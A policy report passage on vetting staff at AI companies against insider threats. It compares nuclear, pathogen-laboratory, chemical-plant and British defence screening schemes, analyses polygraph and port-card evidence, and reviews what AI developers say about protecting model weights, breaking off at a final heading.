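In the port programme, the government enrols workers, checks them and decides who gets a card. AI companies are private employers, and no agency does all this for their staff. Four existing arrangements divide the work between employers and the government. US nuclear plants investigate and approve their own workers, with help from the FBI. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens need the government's approval for each scientist and sometimes have to give their own approval too. Chemical plants relied on the government for a single check, until the law that authorised it expired in 2023. British defence contractors put staff forward for government vetting and monitor them once they are approved.

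### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires every plant operator to run an access authorisation programme. The rule, 10 CFR 73.56 (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*), covers anyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort and anyone who could harm safety or security through a computer, even from off site. An AI engineer who can reach model weights from home is in much the same position as these remote users.

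The operator or its contractor collects nearly all the evidence, with the applicant's written consent:

- Identity. The operator validates the applicant's social security number and, for foreign nationals, their immigration status.
- Employment. It questions every employer from the past year, and the main employer in each month of the two years before that. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the operator has to find another source.
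- Credit. It reviews the applicant's full credit history and looks for signs of identity fraud.
- Character. It interviews referees, who can't be close relatives or share the applicant's home.
- Criminal record. It takes fingerprints for an FBI check. FindLaw's copy of a companion rule, 10 CFR 73.57, indicates that these requests normally go through the NRC.

Every new worker also takes a standardised psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist sets the thresholds in advance, and anyone whose scores cross them has a clinical interview. People in critical jobs have the interview whatever their scores. This group includes armed guards, reactor operators, network administrators and the managers who grant access to others.

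A reviewing official at the operator then decides whether to grant access. The official has to consider the whole criminal record, so the process is closer to a clearance review than to checking TSA's list of disqualifying offences. First-time applicants get no provisional access, because the official must see all the evidence before approving anyone. The official can refuse someone earlier if the evidence is bad enough. The people who collect and handle the evidence also need screening, which is sensible because they could help an accomplice pass.

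After approval, colleagues do much of the monitoring. All workers must pass an examination on recognising worrying behaviour, take a refresher every year and report what they notice. If the official has reason to doubt someone after a report, the official must withdraw that person's access while investigating. Workers must also report their own arrests, and the official reassesses the worker the same day.

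Operators repeat the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for critical jobs. A worker whose checks are overdue loses access until they are done. At least every 31 days, managers must also review the list of people allowed into the most sensitive areas and remove anyone who no longer needs access. An AI company could remove outdated permissions in the same way without government help.

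### Moving between plants

Many contractors work at one plant after another, and repeating the whole investigation each time would waste weeks. Suppose an electrician leaves a plant in good standing and applies to another. What the second plant has to do depends on how long she has been away:

| Time since she last had access | What the new plant must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Obtain consent, take her personal history and verify her identity |
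| 31 to 365 days | Also check her recent employment, normally within five business days of letting her in |
| More than a year but less than three | Check her employment over the whole gap and repeat the psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | Start again |

The new plant can rely on information that other operators have gathered and shared through the Personnel Access Data System. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), a guideline from the industry's trade association, describes the system. Sharing works only if every operator checks people to the same standard, so operators that join the system agree to follow the guideline. They also write it into their security plans, which allows the NRC to enforce it as if it were a regulation.

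An operator that learns something adverse about a worker must also, on the same day, tell any other plant where the worker has access. If one plant has refused someone, no other plant may let that person in, even with an escort, until it has completed a full initial screening. But an operator that suspends access only because its own paperwork is late can't record the suspension as a refusal, and it must erase anything linking the worker to the suspension once the check comes back clean.

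### Who can overrule the operator?

A worker who is refused access has the right to know the reasons, supply more information and get an "impartial and independent internal management review". The worker can also ask for the file, although the operator may remove the names of sources. The worker stays out of the plant during the review. However, the reviewer works for the company that refused access, and a wrong refusal can damage the worker's prospects across the industry.

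Unions have therefore wanted outside arbitrators to hear these cases. The NRC accepted such arbitration from 1991 to 2009, according to a summary of the Seventh Circuit's *Exelon Generation Co., LLC v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd of Elec. Workers* (2012), but a 2009 rewrite of the security rules left the question unclear. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) reports that the court found arbitration was still allowed. NRC staff thought the court had misread the rules and recommended changing them. According to an NRC notice, one option they offered was a rule that only operators could make the final decision.

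On behalf of a union branch with 230 members at the Oyster Creek plant, Rayment (2016) wrote to the NRC to oppose the staff's proposal and called Exelon's procedures for denying access unfair. The commissioners ended the rulemaking in 2019. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third Party Reviews of Access Authorization* (2019) quotes Commissioner Baran, who held that the commission had already settled the matter in 1991, in favour of arbitration. Commissioner Caputo dissented, pointing out that under the rule "only a licensee" (an operator) may grant access.

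Caputo's concern was reasonable, because an arbitrator who orders an operator to restore access comes close to granting it. But arbitrators could review refusals for 18 years before the 2009 rewrite, so the NRC could test her concern against a long record. A nuclear worker whose union contract provides for arbitration can now have an outsider review the refusal itself, which the *Egan* decision generally denies to someone who loses a security clearance. A worker without such a contract has only the internal review.

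### Looser nuclear rules in 2026

The NRC tightened its access rules after the September 2001 attacks and now wants to loosen some of them. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, follows an executive order to reduce burdens on the industry. It would end repeat credit checks and require annual supervisor reviews only for workers whose supervisors seldom deal with them. Operators would audit their programmes every 36 months instead of 24, and their contractors' work every 24 months instead of 12. Operators that join the FBI's Rap Back service, which reports new arrests, could repeat criminal record checks less often.

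The Rap Back change looks like an improvement, but the case for ending credit rechecks is weaker. The NRC says that in its experience the rechecks add little, and criminal record updates and observation by colleagues reveal problems better. But arrest alerts don't cover debt, and people often hide debt from colleagues. Nuclear plants may be able to accept this gap because their main concern is sabotage, but AI companies have more reason to worry about debt because they must also guard against theft.

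The NRC would also remove the detailed steps for verifying identity from the rule and keep some of them in guidance. An NRC notice from February 2026 already discusses cases where an operator validates a foreign worker's immigration status by "evaluating an accumulation of information" instead of the usual method.

Outside scrutiny is also shrinking. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that in April the NRC retired eight of its eleven security inspection procedures, including the one for access authorisation, and moved their most important elements into two new ones. Each of these changes may be reasonable, but together they could let a badly run programme go unnoticed for longer.

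### Pathogen laboratories

US law gives the government more control over who may handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that it considers most dangerous to public health or agriculture. The laboratory submits a scientist's name, and the FBI checks for anything that disqualifies the scientist by law, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. The health or agriculture department then approves or refuses access. The laboratory cannot overrule a refusal, so the scientist has to appeal to the government.

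For the most dangerous agents, such as the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, the laboratory must also run its own suitability programme. The laboratory assesses scientists before they start and keeps watching for problems, partly through reports from colleagues. The government introduced this requirement after the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with the bacterium.

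A scientist therefore needs approval from both the FBI and the laboratory. The FBI can see records that are closed to the laboratory, while the laboratory works with the scientist every day and may notice threats or erratic behaviour long before anyone makes an arrest. The laboratory may be reluctant to act against a valued researcher, but a fixed legal bar removes its discretion in some cases.

### Chemical plants and the terrorist watchlist

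The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), whose risk model the Coast Guard had hoped to borrow, began in 2007 and covered about 3,200 high-risk plants out of some 45,000 that handled hazardous chemicals. CISA, the federal agency that ran the programme, says in *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 12(iv)* that each plant had to run four kinds of background check on staff and unescorted visitors. One was a check for terrorist ties, which no plant could do alone because companies can't see the government's watchlist.

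GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit published in September 2026, describes four ways to do this check. A plant could send names and birth dates directly to CISA. It could rely on a worker's enrolment in another Department of Homeland Security vetting programme, such as the one for drivers of hazardous cargo. It could verify a port worker's card (TWIC) electronically. Or it could look at a credential from any federal programme that periodically checks for terrorist ties. CISA considered the last option less secure, since a guard may not spot a fake or revoked card.

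CISA introduced the check for the riskiest plants in December 2015 and extended it to the others in 2019. By 2023 it was continuously checking about 500,000 people. The department says it found 13 people on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. The true rate may be lower, because worker turnover probably brought the total number checked above 500,000.

It's hard to say how much these 13 matches were worth. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone planned an attack, and the check may also have deterred people who never applied. But CISA spent only about $500,000 a year on it for roughly eight years, or around $1 per person per year and $300,000 per match, not counting what the plants spent. If even one of the 13 would have helped to release a toxic chemical near a city, the programme was well worth the money.

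Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Personnel Surety Program (PSP) Information Collection 1670-0029* says the agency can no longer enforce the standards and has stopped collecting names. Plants can still call referees and check employment, but they have lost the watchlist check. The industry's coordinating council, three trade associations and six companies all told GAO that losing this check was the most serious security problem the lapse had caused. GAO picked them partly for their experience of the programme, so their views may not represent the whole industry. CISA officials also described the gap as a significant risk.

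GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer the check to plants that want it, and ask Congress for authority if necessary. The department refused, citing the legal and privacy problems of collecting personal data, the cost, and the need to provide redress for people wrongly matched. CISA officials added that far more than 3,200 plants might sign up for a voluntary scheme. CISA also has fewer people to run such a scheme, because the active staff supporting its chemical security work fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

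Redress is a fair concern, because a worker who loses a job over a watchlist match can't see the evidence. But CISA ran the check for years despite these difficulties, and it could limit the size of a voluntary scheme. It also told GAO that it had not formally assessed whether its existing powers would allow such a scheme. The department should have settled this before refusing.

### British contractors

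Britain's Industry Personnel Security Assurance scheme covers companies whose staff need access to secret material or sites for defence contracts. According to the UK Government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021), the company confirms that an employee needs vetting, completes the basic checks of identity and employment, and sponsors the application. United Kingdom Security Vetting, a government body, investigates the applicant, and the government decides whether to grant clearance.

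The company is then responsible for aftercare. It must watch for suspicious behaviour and signs that someone is vulnerable to coercion, and tell the vetting body about serious incidents and changes in personal circumstances. It must also keep a register of its vetted staff and review whether they still need their clearances. These duties also cover subcontractor staff the company has sponsored. They end when an employee leaves or another sponsor formally takes over, so a clearance can move with the worker without a gap in responsibility.

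A company generally needs at least 20 vetted staff, or a credible forecast of reaching that number within three years. It must name a board member accountable for personnel security and a controller who runs it day to day. Both must be British nationals and hold clearances. The company must also report any foreign purchase of 5 percent or more of its shares. A hostile state could use such a purchase to gain influence over the people who manage vetted staff.

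A centre in the Ministry of Defence reviews the company every year and asks for fuller evidence every three years. The centre does not publish its scoring criteria. A company that fails cannot appeal, but the government body that awarded the contract can still sponsor its staff. The annual review relies on a form that the company fills in, so the centre may see good written policies and miss a manager who ignores warnings.

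### Who decides, and what needs a statute

| | Nuclear plants | Pathogen laboratories | Chemical plants, until 2023 | British contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the data | The operator or its contractor | The laboratory and the government | The plant | The company for basic checks, then the government |
| Who runs the government checks | The FBI, through the NRC | The FBI | CISA | United Kingdom Security Vetting |
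| Who decides | The operator | The government, and also the laboratory for the most dangerous agents | The plant, under a security plan that CISA approved | The government |
| Who hears a challenge | The operator, or an arbitrator under some union contracts | The government, if it made the refusal | The government, for a watchlist match | The government |
| Whether the result moves with the worker | Yes, and so does a refusal | The government's approval can, but a new laboratory makes its own judgement | Partly, if the worker held another federal credential | Yes, to a new sponsor |

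An employer can do much of what nuclear operators do without a special statute. It can question former employers and referees if the applicant consents. It can also train staff to report concerns, review access lists every month, pay for independent audits and promise arbitration to people it refuses. General employment and privacy law limits screening, particularly credit and psychological checks.

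The FBI needs legal authority to search its fingerprint files for a private employer, and even TSA has had trouble getting full criminal records. A watchlist check may not need a new statute, since GAO thinks CISA might be able to offer the check under its existing powers. But CISA stopped checking names when the CFATS law expired, and three years later it has not resumed.

A statute also makes a scheme binding on every company. Companies could set up a shared database by contract, as nuclear operators partly did, but a company that stayed out could hire someone the others had refused without learning why they refused. The NRC's rule closes this gap by requiring every operator to share refusals. Similarly, the fixed bars for pathogen laboratories prevent any one laboratory from using laxer standards to attract scientists.

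The British scheme rests on government policy and contracts. Companies accept its audits because they want defence work, and they can sponsor staff for vetting only when the work requires it. An AI company with no such contract could copy the aftercare rules, but it could not have the government vet its researchers through the scheme.

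## How well does screening stop insiders?

Screening works best against people whose records already show a problem, such as a false identity, a serious conviction or a place on a watchlist, and much less well against a spy with a clean record. Spies are also so rare that nearly everyone an imperfect test flags will be innocent. Nobody knows how many thefts or attacks screening prevents, and two official reviews of the port workers' card could not determine the number.

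### The arithmetic of rare events

The clearest figures concern the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Some US agencies use it to look for spies among their own staff. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. The agency can make the test strict or lenient by changing how strong a reaction counts as a failure:

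| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Innocent people flagged for each spy caught | About 200 | About 20 |

On the strict test, 80 percent of the spies fail and 84 percent of the innocent employees pass. Because innocent employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1, someone who fails has only a 1 in 201 chance of being a spy. Far fewer innocent people fail the lenient test, but eight of the ten spies pass it.

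The number of innocent people flagged for each spy caught is *f*(1 − *b*) / (*s* × *b*), where *b* is the share of employees who are spies (the base rate), *s* is the share of spies the test catches and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. For the strict test, this is 0.16 × 0.999 / (0.8 × 0.001), or about 200.

An appendix to the council's report, National Academies Press' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, gives this number for other tests and other groups of people. It measures accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table assumes that each test is strict enough to catch 80 percent of the guilty:

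| Share who are guilty | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.80 | Accuracy 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Improving the test from 0.70 to 0.90 cuts the number of false accusations per spy by about two-thirds, while testing a group in which guilt is ten times as common cuts that number by at least nine-tenths. A detective who has good reason to suspect someone can therefore learn a lot from a test that is almost useless for screening a whole workforce.

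Real spies may be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If he was the only one, the strict test would have flagged about 16,000 innocent agents and had a one-in-five chance of missing him. If nine others were never caught, the test would have flagged about 2,000 innocent agents for each spy it found.

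The same arithmetic applies to background checks. Suppose half of all spies and 5 percent of honest employees have serious debts. If an employer with 10,000 staff, including 10 spies, dismissed everyone with serious debts, it would remove 5 spies and about 500 honest people. Debt is therefore a poor reason to dismiss someone, though it may be a good reason to ask more questions.

A second check can reduce the number of suspects. If the 1,606 people who failed the strict polygraph took another test that was equally good and completely independent, about 6 spies and 256 innocent people would fail both. A third test would leave 5 spies and 41 innocent people, or about eight innocent people for each spy, but by then the agency would have cleared half the spies. Real checks are also not independent, because a spy with a well-prepared story will tell it to every investigator. The council found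 no serious research on how well the polygraph works when combined with other screening methods.

### How accurate is the polygraph?

These examples assume an accuracy of 0.90, which the National Research Council considered higher than agencies can expect in practice. The council found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results. Most of these experiments involved mock crimes, where a volunteer who is caught lying loses very little. The council thought laboratory studies overstated the polygraph's accuracy, and that field studies did too, partly because their examiners sometimes knew the evidence against the suspect.

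Screening is harder than investigating a crime because the questions are vaguer. An employee knows whether she took a particular file home yesterday. But if an examiner asks whether she has ever revealed secrets, she may worry about something she once told her husband and react more strongly than a spy would. Of the 57 studies the council used to estimate accuracy, only four included general questions like this, and even those began with a specific incident.

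People can also learn to control the responses the machine measures. Laboratory evidence suggests that some liars can pass this way, although the council could not tell whether trained examiners would notice. A foreign intelligence service has the time and money to prepare its agents, so the test may be least effective against the people an AI company most needs to catch. Honest people who feel the examiner already suspects them may react like liars, which could be a particular problem for researchers from countries the company regards as threats.

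A polygraph test lenient enough to accuse few innocent people will also miss many spies. The Defense Department reported that in 8,784 polygraph examinations, 290 people, or about 3 percent, reacted significantly or provided substantive information. In the council's statistical model, a test with an accuracy of 0.80 that wrongly fails 3 percent of innocent people catches about a quarter of spies.

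Robert Hanssen's case shows how little polygraph testing might achieve. Hanssen spied from inside the FBI for 15 years. After his arrest, the bureau tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1 percent had results it could not resolve. The National Research Council judged that Hanssen would probably have passed three such tests over his career. In its model, a test with an accuracy of 0.80 that wrongly fails 1 percent of innocent people has about a 13 percent chance of catching a spy each time. Three independent tests would catch him about a third of the time, and the true chance is probably lower because someone who can stay calm once can probably do it again.

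The council concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees. If they did use it, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. Its study focused on the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The department later narrowed its testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

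That change reduces the number of false accusations but doesn't make the test more accurate. The council pointed out that an innocent person who still has to take it is just as likely to fail. But failing may be stronger evidence of spying if spies are concentrated among the people still tested, which is plausible because those who recruit spies look for people with access to the best secrets.

### Two attempts to evaluate the port card

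The port workers' card (TWIC) shows why a screening programme is no easier to evaluate than a single spy hunt, even though it produces millions of records. From August 2008 to May 2011, TSA tested electronic card readers at ports and on vessels whose operators had volunteered. The trial was meant to show how well the readers worked and whether they slowed traffic, so that the Coast Guard could write rules for using them.

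GAO reviewed the trial in 2013 and found the results incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable. The readers could not record why a card had failed, and nobody wrote the reasons down, so TSA could not tell whether a problem came from the card, the reader or the worker. TSA also lacked clear figures from before the readers were installed, so it could not measure what difference they made. The participating ports did not record when they refused someone entry, which would have been the most obvious evidence that the readers kept people out.

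The Department of Homeland Security told Congress that cards and readers provided a critical layer of port security, but the trial had collected no data to support this. GAO had warned in 2009 that the trial was badly planned, and the department had agreed to write an evaluation plan but never did. GAO investigators also ran covert tests at four ports. GAO then advised Congress to stop the reader rule until someone had properly assessed whether the card improved security.

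Congress ordered a broader study in 2016, which the department assigned to a research centre run by RAND. DHS's *Results from the Assessment of the Risk Mitigation Value* (2020) summarises it. The researchers visited 164 facilities in 45 port areas, conducted 195 interviews and studied government data. They concluded that the card works best against known or suspected terrorists who need regular access to a port, because TSA would find them on a watchlist and refuse them a card. It works less well against someone who needs to get in only once and can slip past a guard or enter with an escort. It may also miss an extremist unknown to the authorities, however good the card readers are.

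Most of the security managers interviewed thought the card improved security. But about two-thirds of the facility operators also ran their own background checks on at least some workers, often because they were more worried about theft or violence than terrorism. High-risk facilities were overrepresented in the sample, so this share may be lower elsewhere.

The researchers could not estimate how much the card reduces the risk of an attack. Attacks on ports are too rare to compare before and after its introduction, and the card's effect depends on the guards and gates around it. It probably helped a good deal at ports that had hardly controlled access before, but may have added little at ports with strong controls.

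They instead asked how many attacks the reader rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost. They put that cost at $37.7 million a year. Dividing the estimated damage from an attack by this figure gives the longest acceptable gap between prevented attacks:

| Type of attack | Estimated damage | Readers must prevent one every |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives carried by a passenger or passerby | $2.0 billion | 54 years |
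| Truck bomb | $3.3 billion | 87 years |
| Armed assault team | $7.3 billion | 195 years |

To meet the target of one prevented attack every 54 years, the card readers would have to stop attacks that a guard looking at the card would not. The researchers doubted that the readers would meet this target. The Coast Guard had earlier calculated that one prevented attack every 229 years would be enough, but it had underestimated the cost of the readers and counted only the most damaging type of attack at each facility.

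This calculation covers the card readers but not the background checks. If 2.3 million cardholders each pay about $124 every five years, the checks and cards cost roughly $57 million a year. On the same damage estimates, they would have to prevent one attack every 36 to 129 years to justify that cost. That is possible, but neither TSA nor its critics can show whether it has happened.

### Does screening deter people?

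Supporters of screening can fairly reply that these evaluations miss its main benefit, deterrence. A terrorist or spy who doesn't apply because he expects to be caught appears in no record. The RAND researchers could not determine how many people hadn't applied because they knew they would fail. Even that figure would have combined dangerous people with harmless former prisoners who had read the list of disqualifying offences and decided not to apply.

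Deterrence depends on what people believe about a check. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake machine they believe is real. It thought polygraph screening probably deterred some misconduct and produced some confessions, but the evidence for this was anecdotal or indirect. It warned that a technique will lose these effects in the long run if people learn that it doesn't work.

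An AI company could not use an experiment to measure how well screening stops insiders. Suppose two companies each employ 3,000 people, only one screens them, and 1 in 1,000 would become a spy without screening. The company that doesn't screen would have about three spies. If the other had two, the difference could easily be chance, and some spies at both companies would never be discovered.

Deterrence probably works better on individuals than on states. A person who wants to sell secrets may give up when he learns that the company will check his finances every year, but an intelligence service can try someone else. Screening still helps by making the service's job slower and more expensive, but the company should not count every agent it scares away as a theft prevented.

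### When screening makes security worse

Passing a polygraph test is weaker evidence of innocence than people tend to think. In the council's example, 1 in 1,000 employees is a spy. That proportion falls to 1 in 1,245 among those who pass the lenient test and to about 1 in 4,200 among those who pass the strict one. Yet the council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing clears someone of suspicion.

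Trusting everyone who passes a screening test can do more harm than the test does good. Suppose a lenient test removes two of ten spies, and the employer then relaxes its other precautions. If each remaining spy becomes more than 25 percent more likely to succeed, the employer will lose more secrets than it would have without the test. Letting vetted engineers skip an approval step could easily make that much difference.

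Wrong accusations also damage security. The council described how the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases and effectively suspended the officers concerned, some for years, which devastated morale. At an AI company with 3,000 staff, the strict test would put about 480 honest people under suspicion. Some would leave, and other people would never apply. The council observed that losing a nuclear physicist does more harm than losing a baggage screener, because physicists are harder to replace. Experienced AI researchers are also hard to replace.

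These arguments are strong against the polygraph but weaker against checks of recorded facts. A passport comparison or a court record can be wrong, but the company can usually find out by asking for a document. Such checks cost little and exclude people who would otherwise get in under a false name. They can still create false confidence, because a clean record means only that nobody has recorded a problem.

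### Which insiders can a check find?

A check at the door would not necessarily have stopped Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, because his job gave him access to the bacterium. The former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets was also an employee, not an intruder. To decide whether screening could stop someone like them, an employer has to ask which facts were on record and when they appeared. Some invented cases show how much the answers vary:

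| Insider | What screening might find | When | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with a stolen identity | A face that doesn't match the true owner's passport photograph | Before hiring | A genuine passport obtained by fraud |
| An engineer with a fraud conviction | A court record | Before hiring | Frauds that nobody reported |
| An engineer who sells secrets to pay her debts | Missed payments, and later unexplained wealth | After hiring, if credit checks continue | Payments in cash |
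| A researcher who secretly works for a foreign rival | A company registration or undeclared travel | After hiring, if someone looks | A business in a relative's name |
| A researcher who leaks secrets for a cause | Remarks that worry colleagues | Perhaps days before the leak | A decision he tells no one about |
| An agent whom a state trained before he applied | Gaps in a prepared life story | Before hiring, with luck | A true life story with only the recruitment left out |
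| A tired administrator who leaves a server open | Very little | Usually after the mistake | The mistake itself |

Screening before hiring deals well with the first two. The next three become visible only after the person has joined, if at all, which fits Martin and Mercer's finding that most known insiders turned after they were hired. Detecting these three depends on rechecks and on colleagues who report what they notice, and those reports help only if the company acts on them.

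Martin and Mercer believe that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power can do the most harm. That power also helps them prepare for the checks, so a programme can remove most dishonest applicants and still fail to stop the most damaging theft. The number of applicants an AI company rejects is therefore a poor measure of its screening.

### Limiting what one person can do

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* separates an insider's means, motive and opportunity. It treats vetting as evidence about motive and access controls as evidence about opportunity. An employer can observe opportunity much more reliably than motive, because it can list the people who can copy a file but not those who want to.

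Suppose 300 employees can each copy a company's model weights alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. The chance that at least one of them is a spy is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. A check that catches half of all spies would reduce this to 14 percent. Cutting access to 30 people, without any check, would reduce it to 3 percent. Anyone recruiting spies would then concentrate on those 30, so the real benefit would be smaller. But 30 people would also be much easier to investigate thoroughly, and the company could require two of them to approve any copy.

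The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to share this preference for technical limits. They identified personnel vetting as a priority for AI security but did not rank it among the ten most important. The top ten did include tamper-resistant hardware for weights and protected computing for sensitive files. The ranking is the judgement of a little over 20 people rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the council's advice to rely less on employee screening and make espionage difficult in other ways.

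A company should first cut the number of people with access to model weights, then screen those who remain. Screening alone is a reasonable defence against impostors and people with serious criminal records, and rechecks can catch some employees whose debts or outside work leave a trace. To guard against carelessness and trained agents, the company should limit what any one account can do, because it will often have no warning about the person using it.

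Limits work less well for training methods, because researchers can memorise them. A company can divide a project so that fewer people know all of it, but this slows research, and some people will still need to know the whole project. For those people, screening and attentive colleagues are among the few defences available, though a well-prepared spy may get past both.

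## What screening do AI companies do now, and what do governments ask of them?

AI companies publish more about who may access their model weights than about how they vet those people. Anthropic says it vets its staff strictly, and OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, but their statements to the press reveal little about which checks they run or how often. In June 2026 the US government offered to help interested companies with vetting.

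### What the safety policies promise

Most leading AI developers have published a policy on models with dangerous capabilities, which usually covers how they will stop thieves from copying the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. The table draws on its quotations from six companies:

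| Company | What the security was meant to stop | Limits inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers, including its own employees and untargeted state campaigns | Controls on unauthorised privileges, with audits and tests by expert attackers |
| OpenAI | Threats particular to frontier AI | Access management and operational security, among six required practices |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers of rising skill, on levels in line with RAND's | Depends on the level |
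| Meta | Hacking and theft | A core research team for high-risk models, a small number of experts for critical ones |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Weights open mainly to core research, safety and security teams |
| xAI | A motivated attacker who does not work for a state | "Appropriate" information security standards |

Many of these promises apply only once a model becomes dangerous enough. Meta's and Microsoft's limits depend on a model's risk rating, so the weights of a lower-risk model may be accessible to far more people.

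None of the security passages that METR quotes from these six companies mentions background checks on staff. METR shortens several of the passages, including OpenAI's, so the full policies may mention them. A company can also screen staff without promising to in a safety policy.

xAI claimed only that its security could stop thieves without state backing, which excludes a North Korean operative who gets a remote job under a stolen identity. Anthropic included its own employees among the attackers it named, but the state attacks it listed were broad campaigns that don't single out a target. That description leaves out an intelligence officer who spends a year befriending one engineer.

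Google DeepMind recommended level 2 security for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate the public on a large scale. It recommended level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research. RAND's scale covers insider threats only at SL3 and above. If DeepMind's levels work the same way, its policy allowed the company to keep a model that helps people make chemical weapons under security that doesn't account for dishonest employees. Google may well protect such models better in practice.

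DeepMind recommended security level 4 for models that could fully automate its research teams' work, but said the whole field would have to adopt it. Strict security slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals.

Microsoft gave the most detail about the top of its scale. It expected to need tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Both measures would also hinder a dishonest employee.

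### What the companies are reported to do

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had begun to screen staff and recruits more tightly because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to access their data. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which summarises the report, adds that the investment firm Sequoia had encouraged some of the companies it backs to increase vetting. It also mentions concerns about xenophobia, since many skilled workers at these companies have Asian ancestry.

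Anthropic told the same newspaper in November 2026 that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). "Strict" vetting could mean anything from a criminal record search to the interviews that precede a Top Secret clearance.

In a filing with the US securities regulator before its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. Vetting staff only when they are hired could catch false identities but would miss pressure applied later.

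Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring people to investigate insiders. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports, citing the job data firm Revelio Labs, that Anthropic recruited for 33 such roles in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from 9. Huxiu is a Chinese business site that reposted the article from a social media account, so the numbers warrant some caution.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. The investigator would work with the legal and personnel departments to piece together evidence from logs, access records and interviews. In early 2024 OpenAI asked for only three years' experience for a similar role. Investigators are useful because most known insiders became threats after they were hired, but they depend on logs and reports from colleagues to find cases.

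Huxiu also reports that security officers recommend polygraphs and checks of social media and personal finances. The National Research Council's figures suggest that a company would be unwise to use polygraphs. Huxiu adds that security teams have no veto, which makes it hard for them to restrain executives. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, federal rules require the reviewing official to withdraw a worker's access while investigating a serious doubt about the worker.

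OpenAI and Meta have also tightened physical security. Constantin, again relaying the Financial Times, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, and a Meta building for its Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former director of the National Security Agency. These measures and appointments show that the companies take spying seriously, but they are little evidence of how carefully the companies check new researchers.

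OpenAI also trains its staff to recognise spies. In one scenario, a stranger brings a child to a playground, befriends an employee and asks about work. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI tells employees to keep company logos out of sight in public and to wipe whiteboards in case a foreign power has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google give similar warnings. The reported training mostly covers approaches by outsiders, while nuclear workers must also learn to notice and report worrying behaviour in colleagues.

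### Wide access at OpenAI

OpenAI employees had been worried about access inside the company since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack.

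OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that its shared store does not contain model weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. According to another source, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on improving its security infrastructure in August 2026.

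Even if OpenAI is right about the weights, it could hardly deeply investigate everyone who reads the code. The codebase's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material for them.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is intense. He is one former employee, but his comment fits what other staff told AsiaOne's sources about their meetings with management. Screening also slows companies down, for example when a researcher has to wait two months for approval before starting work.

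### The recorder behind the television

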